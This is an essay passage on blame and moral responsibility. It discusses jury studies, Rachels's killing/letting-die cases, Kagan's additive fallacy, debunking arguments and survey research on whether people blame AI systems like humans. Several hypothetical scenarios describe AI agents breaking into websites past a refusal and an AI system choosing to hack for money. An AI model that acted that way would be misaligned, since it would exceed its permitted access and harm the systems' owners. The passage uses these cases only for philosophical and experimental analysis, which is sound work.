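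Nguyen and colleagues tested the path model more directly. Before dividing the fault, their jurors answered yes-or-no questions about whether each person or company had caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. The researchers used these answers to rank the parties, so that, for example, a party that should and could have prevented the harm ranked above one that only could have.

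The ranking predicted quite well who would get more fault. Among parties that had contributed to the harm unintentionally, the higher-ranked one got at least as much fault as the lower in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled each juror's numbers at random. The ranking was much worse at predicting amounts. Parties with identical answers got shares within 10 points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs, against 27 per cent by chance. This doesn't refute the path model, because the model doesn't require the answers to determine an exact share. But the test may overstate the model's accuracy, because jurors had just answered questions about the same factors. The test also left out the AI system, so it doesn't show whether people reason about a machine in the same way.

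The path model implies that the victim's share of blame shouldn't grow faster than anyone else's when a juror learns that software can't bear legal fault, because this tells the juror nothing new about what the victim should or could have done. That held in most of the answers that had blamed the AI system, which favours the model, but by the proportional measure the victim's share did grow faster in 13 of 95. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, had already suggested that some cases may be exceptions to standard models of blame. Blame validation might explain these 13 answers if the jurors wanted somebody to hold responsible and found the victim the easiest target, though the experiment didn't measure how they felt about him.

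The behaviour of the juror who settled on exactly 51 per cent could support either theory. Alicke's theory would explain why the number changed before any new evidence arrived. The path model would explain why the juror justified the number with a supposed fact about the company and didn't mention the money, because wanting the novelist to be paid isn't an acceptable ground for blaming anyone.

A better way to separate the theories would be to repeat the role swap and vary a detail unrelated to the hack, such as whether the hacker had been rude to a bank clerk the week before. If people answered the path model's questions without bias, this detail shouldn't affect how much they blamed either Brown or the AI system. On Alicke's model, the rude hacker should get more blame, and the increase might be larger for Brown if people find a rude man more offensive than a rude machine.

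## What thought experiments and surveys can prove

Philosophers try to find out whether something matters morally by changing one detail of a story and leaving the rest alone. They usually consult their own judgement, whereas psychologists who make the same kind of comparison survey several hundred people. Either method can seem to prove more than it does, partly because it is very hard to change only one detail.

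### Two men and a bathtub

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) used the method to attack the idea that killing is in itself worse than letting someone die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he walks in, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, and would have held him under if necessary.

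In a thought experiment by Rachels, Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his own cousin die. Rachels insisted that the cases be alike in every other way, since otherwise we couldn't tell which difference we were reacting to. He thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Most real killings do seem worse than most real cases of letting die, but Rachels attributed this to other factors, such as the murderer's greed and the doctor's kindness.

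The Smith and Jones cases may be less alike than they look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Scott Hill objected in 2018 that Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith had no drowning child to ignore. Hill imagines a third man who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway, and thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. She thinks that if killing one of them would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

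### Changing the actor, then the intention

We can treat the break-ins in the same way. If the man who breaks into the agency's website out of spite sent an AI agent to do it instead, he would be just as much to blame. By Rachels's reasoning, it makes no moral difference in itself whether a person or a machine carries out a break-in. But it makes a very large difference if the person who sends the agent only wants to know about spending on skin medicines and has no idea that it will break in. Intention seems to explain all of that difference.

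But suppose a research assistant wants the same answer and, meaning no harm, gets past the website's refusal herself. Here it does seem to matter whether she or the AI agent acts. She wronged the agency because she knew it had refused her and went in anyway. If the AI agent isn't a moral agent, it had no duty to stay out, and the person who gave it the question may have taken every care.

This pair isn't exactly alike either, because the assistant understands what a refusal is and the AI agent may not. We can remove that difference by supposing that she reasonably but mistakenly thinks the agency has given her permission and the refusal is a fault in the website. She still gets in and is still human, but it is now hard to see why she would deserve more blame than the AI agent. This suggests that her understanding made the difference, and that being human mattered only because people normally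 have that understanding.

### The additive fallacy

The actor matters in one of these pairs of cases but not in another. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued that Rachels's method can't account for this, because generalizing from the bathtub case to all killing requires assuming that a factor that matters anywhere matters everywhere. Kagan traced this assumption to a view of morality in which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever other factors are present. He saw no reason to expect the factors to add, since they might multiply or combine in a more complicated way.

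The method also gives contradictory results. Fiona Woollard shows this in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* with a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured people to hospital. In one version, she drives past a man in the path of a rolling boulder, because the other two would die if she stopped to free him. In another, the boulder is blocking the road, and she pushes it onto him. The same man dies and the same two people live, but she is allowed to drive past him and is not allowed to crush him. By Rachels's reasoning, this pair would show that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and the bathtub case would show that it isn't.

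One explanation is that Jones's willingness to kill a child for money is so appalling that we can't detect a subtler moral difference. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's comparison with two wines. If we mix both with the very bitter juice of green persimmons and can't taste a difference, that doesn't show the wines are the same.

Intention could matter only when the actor is a moral agent, as it would if blame were multiplied by agency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder's own blame is 4 points for entering, plus 5 if it wants to do damage, and that this total is multiplied by 1 if the intruder is a moral agent and by 0 if it isn't. Wanting to do damage then adds 5 points if the intruder is a moral agent and none otherwise.

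| Intruder | Only wants a figure from the files | Also wants to cause an outage |
|---|---|---|
| A person | (4 + 0) × 1 = 4 | (4 + 5) × 1 = 9 |
| An AI agent that isn't a moral agent | (4 + 0) × 0 = 0 | (4 + 5) × 0 = 0 |

Intention would make a difference of 5 points for people, but a philosopher who compared only the two AI agents would find no difference and might conclude that intention never matters. The AI agent that has the outage as its goal is more dangerous, and its developers have more to explain, but nobody has an extra complaint against the agent. If a thief had told it to cause the outage, we would judge the thief by the top row, because he is a moral agent and the intention is his.

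The table shows only that we can't learn what intention contributes from cases about machines and then apply the answer to hackers, or the other way round. It doesn't prove that intention matters when a person causes harm, because Thomson and Scanlon could accept it as a table of blame and deny that a similar table would hold for permissibility.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks that Kagan's target is a naive kind of addition. Brown's example is Kant's view that happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when he is vicious. Naive addition can't allow this, because it gives happiness a fixed value. It also fails because it implies that everything is worth nothing. If the value of "A and B" is always the value of A plus the value of B, then "A and A", which is just A, must be worth twice as much as A, and this is possible only if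 A is worth nothing.

The mistake is to count twice whatever A and B have in common. Brown shows that sums without this double counting are compatible with Kant's view, because the items added can be compound facts, such as the fact that someone is either happy or not virtuous. We could likewise treat "a moral agent wants to do damage" as a single item, which is present for the hacker and absent for both AI agents. Addition would then be defensible, but Rachels's argument would still fail, because we couldn't tell from one pair of cases what intention contributes in all the others.

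Warren Quinn raised a different objection, that the bathtub cases test the wrong thing. He thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm affects how strong a reason people need, but needn't affect how badly they behave when they have no good reason. In his example, the police can more easily be justified in entering your home without permission than your neighbours can, but when the police have no justification, their break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's.

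The same may be true of intention. The vandal and the thief who broke into a hospital's computers both lacked a good reason, so comparing them can't test the doctrine of double effect, which concerns what good reasons can justify. Comparing the two engineers who cut off a hospital's network is a better test, because both had good reasons.

### From what people judge to what is right

Woollard adds that even a perfect pair of cases would show only that we *treat* a distinction as morally important. A survey has the same limit, however many people answer it. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave a human hacker about 20 points more blame than an AI system that made the same choice. To conclude that the hacker deserves more blame, we also have to assume that their judgements are a good guide to what people and machines deserve. Nor do the judgements by themselves refute a theory that conflicts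 with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* notes that a theory's defender can say that people often judge wrongly.

In some early experiments, moral judgements seemed to change with the order of the stories or with how disgusted people felt, which made the judgements look very unreliable. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of this research, cautiously concludes that some people, in some cases, respond to things they ought to ignore. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) describes the most popular defence, which is that philosophers are experts and almost all of the early experiments tested people without their training. Expertise may not help much, though, since the judges and attorneys who rated harms also thought intentional ones more severe than accidental ones of the same size.

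Some of the worrying results have not held up. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Knobe (2020) writes that he used to believe people's moral judgements changed when they washed their hands or drank something disgusting. When researchers repeated those experiments, they did not find the effects. This gives us less reason to worry that irrelevant circumstances sway moral judgements. But stable judgements can still be wrong, and people could be consistently wrong about machines.

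### Debunking an intuition

The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene think that we can sometimes show an intuition to be mistaken by finding out what causes it. Their main evidence is that most people would turn a runaway trolley onto one man to save five, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge for the same purpose. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged such cases. They proposed that quick emotional processes produce the judgement against pushing, and that slower reasoning produces the judgement in favour of saving the greater number. The argument from there runs roughly as follows:

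1. People judge pushing the man more harshly than turning the trolley, though each act kills one person and saves five.
2. They do so because harming someone at close quarters sets off an emotional reaction.
3. Whether a killing happens at close quarters is morally irrelevant.
4. So the reaction gives us no reason to think that pushing is worse.

Singer and Greene draw the much broader conclusion that we should discount intuitions typical of deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and keep those typical of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

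Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies with a dilemma. Someone could argue that the judgement against pushing is unreliable simply because it is emotional, but that doesn't follow, since emotions might respond to exactly the right things. Alternatively, the argument can rely on premise 3, which is a moral judgement that no brain scan supports. The neuroscience is then unnecessary, because we only need to know which features of a case people react to, and we could learn that from a survey that varied the distance.

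Greene answered Berker in notes on Berker's article and in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). In the 2014 paper, he argues that quick reactions are trustworthy only where evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to correct them, and that it would take a kind of miracle for them to get an unfamiliar problem right. If so, we should trust our first reaction to a burglar much more than our first reaction to an AI agent, which almost nobody had encountered until recently. This seems a sensible warning, but the slower reasoning Greene recommends also has to begin with some judgements about what matters.

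Singer explains the reaction to pushing partly by evolution, since our ancestors could only kill each other at close quarters. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Guy Kahane asked where such debunking would stop, since evolution may equally explain why we think that pain is bad, a judgement consequentialists need. Singer believes that reason alone can support impartial concern for everyone's welfare, but that is a claim in moral philosophy that experiments don't settle.

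Kahane and his colleagues also questioned the evidence in a 2012 brain-imaging study, which included dilemmas where the consequentialist answer is the intuitive one, such as lying to spare somebody harm. Brain activity differed mostly between intuitive and counterintuitive answers, rather than between consequentialist and non-consequentialist ones.

Debunking arguments would work better against the different judgements people make about humans and machines than against the weight people give to intention. Malle's participants blamed a human-looking robot about as much as a person, but they blamed a mechanical-looking robot differently. Nearly everyone would agree that a robot's looks are irrelevant to what it deserves, so we have reason to distrust that part of the participants' judgement. To debunk the weight people give to intention, we would need the premise that an attacker's aims are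 morally irrelevant, which Strawson and the defenders of double effect deny, as does Scanlon where blame is concerned.

### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers take a middle position between trusting intuitions and discarding them. John Rawls named it *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We begin with our considered judgements, the ones we make when calm, well informed and with nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. Whenever a principle and a judgement conflict, we give up whichever we are less sure of, and we continue until our principles and judgements fit together.

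For example, we might start with the judgement that the man with the grudge behaved worse than the people who ran the Medicare agent. The principle that conduct is as bad as the damage it does can't explain this if the damage was the same. The principle that only people who mean harm are to blame does explain it, but it also implies that the borrower whose program shut down a hospital's network and led to a patient's death is blameless. Most of us are surer that he is to blame than we are of the principle. A scale that ranks purpose above recklessness, and recklessness above negligence, fits both judgements.

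That scale is then a reason to doubt the greater anger most people feel at the unluckier of two equally careless laboratories. We might keep the scale and distrust the anger, since Cushman's experiments suggest that the anger comes partly from looking for whoever caused the harm. Experiments can therefore change our conclusions even if we don't settle moral questions by majority opinion.

Singer objects that this method can simply make our prejudices consistent. Its defenders usually reply that we should consider more, such as rival moral theories and what psychologists know about the sources of our judgements. Even then, a careful person who starts out certain that intentions affect permissibility and another who is as sure as Thomson that they don't could reach different positions, each of them consistent.

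### What participants in AI studies may be judging

Experiments about AI can contribute to this process only if participants are judging what the researchers think they are judging. This is hard to ensure, partly because "AI" can mean very different things. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans about 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, a cat and a corporation. Each participant rated half of them, each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description. The researchers measured moral agency by averaging answers, from 0 to 100, to two questions: how wrong it would be for this thing to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

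A robot vacuum cleaner scored 23, a self-driving Tesla 55, and an adult human 94. The Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT the same as a cat. So when a story mentions "an AI system", a participant who imagines something like the car may blame it far more than one who imagines something like the vacuum cleaner.

The scores didn't simply follow how capable participants thought each system was. They rated Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy, highest of the AI systems for planning and self-control, but rated only two of the others lower for moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that participants may have been thinking about how much harm each system could do. Among the AI systems, a perceived capacity for pain and pleasure predicted moral agency about as well as perceived planning and self-control did. This finding is closer to Véliz's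 view than the result of the potato-farm experiment, in which giving a robot emotions made no difference. However, these two sets of perceived capacities together explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in moral agency.

Researchers could test whether this affects the hacking studies by telling the same story about a chatbot, a household robot and an office agent, changing only the description of the system. They could also ask participants afterwards what they had pictured. Ladak and colleagues mention a small study in which Hwang and Won asked 36 students to draw "AI", a robot and Siri, among other things.

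Participants may also treat the AI system as a stand-in for the company that made it. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their two questions can't fully separate the system from the company, though after a further analysis they thought this was unlikely to explain their results. Carro and Lagnado's findings count somewhat against the idea, because participants' blame of the AI system didn't change significantly in the study that added a developer. If they had blamed the system only as a stand-in for the developer, they should have blamed it less once they could blame the developer directly.

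A better test would include the developer in every version and change only how careful it had been. In one version, an independent inquiry finds that the developer skipped its safety checks. In another, the inquiry finds that the developer did everything it should have. The AI system does the same thing in both. If participants blame the system less when the developer was careful, their ratings of the system partly reflect their judgment of the developer. If they blame the system more, they may be looking for someone other than the developer to hold responsible.

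Participants may also be using words such as "knew" and "wanted" loosely, which Stuart and Kneer's check couldn't rule out. Researchers could make them choose between "the system knew whose money it was" and "the system stored information about whose money it was, but didn't know anything". Ladak's participants gave a plate an average of 9 out of 100 for moral agency, so a score above zero doesn't mean that people literally believe what they seem to say. Researchers should therefore also ask about something that plainly has no mind, such as a spreadsheet formula that deletes records. If participants are nearly as willing to say that the formula "wanted" to delete the records as they are to say this of an AI system, their answers about AI systems are weak evidence of what they believe.

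Finally, the stories describe motives that a real system may not have. Carro and Lagnado's participants had to accept that the AI system had chosen to hack for the money, just as Sparrow's readers have to accept that his aircraft had reasons for its attack. We can learn from such cases how to judge a machine if it has motives like these, but people investigating a real break-in can only infer motives from the agent's behaviour, its written reasoning and the results of whatever tests they can run.

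Researchers could test how much this matters by giving one group the usual story and another a plain log of what the system did, with no mention of motives. A third group would get the log and the results of a behavioural test, like Ward and colleagues', of what the system was trying to do. If the second group blamed the system much less than the first, the usual ratings would depend heavily on motives the researchers wrote into the story. If the third group blamed it more than the second, participants would be responding to evidence about the system's aims that investigators could actually obtain.
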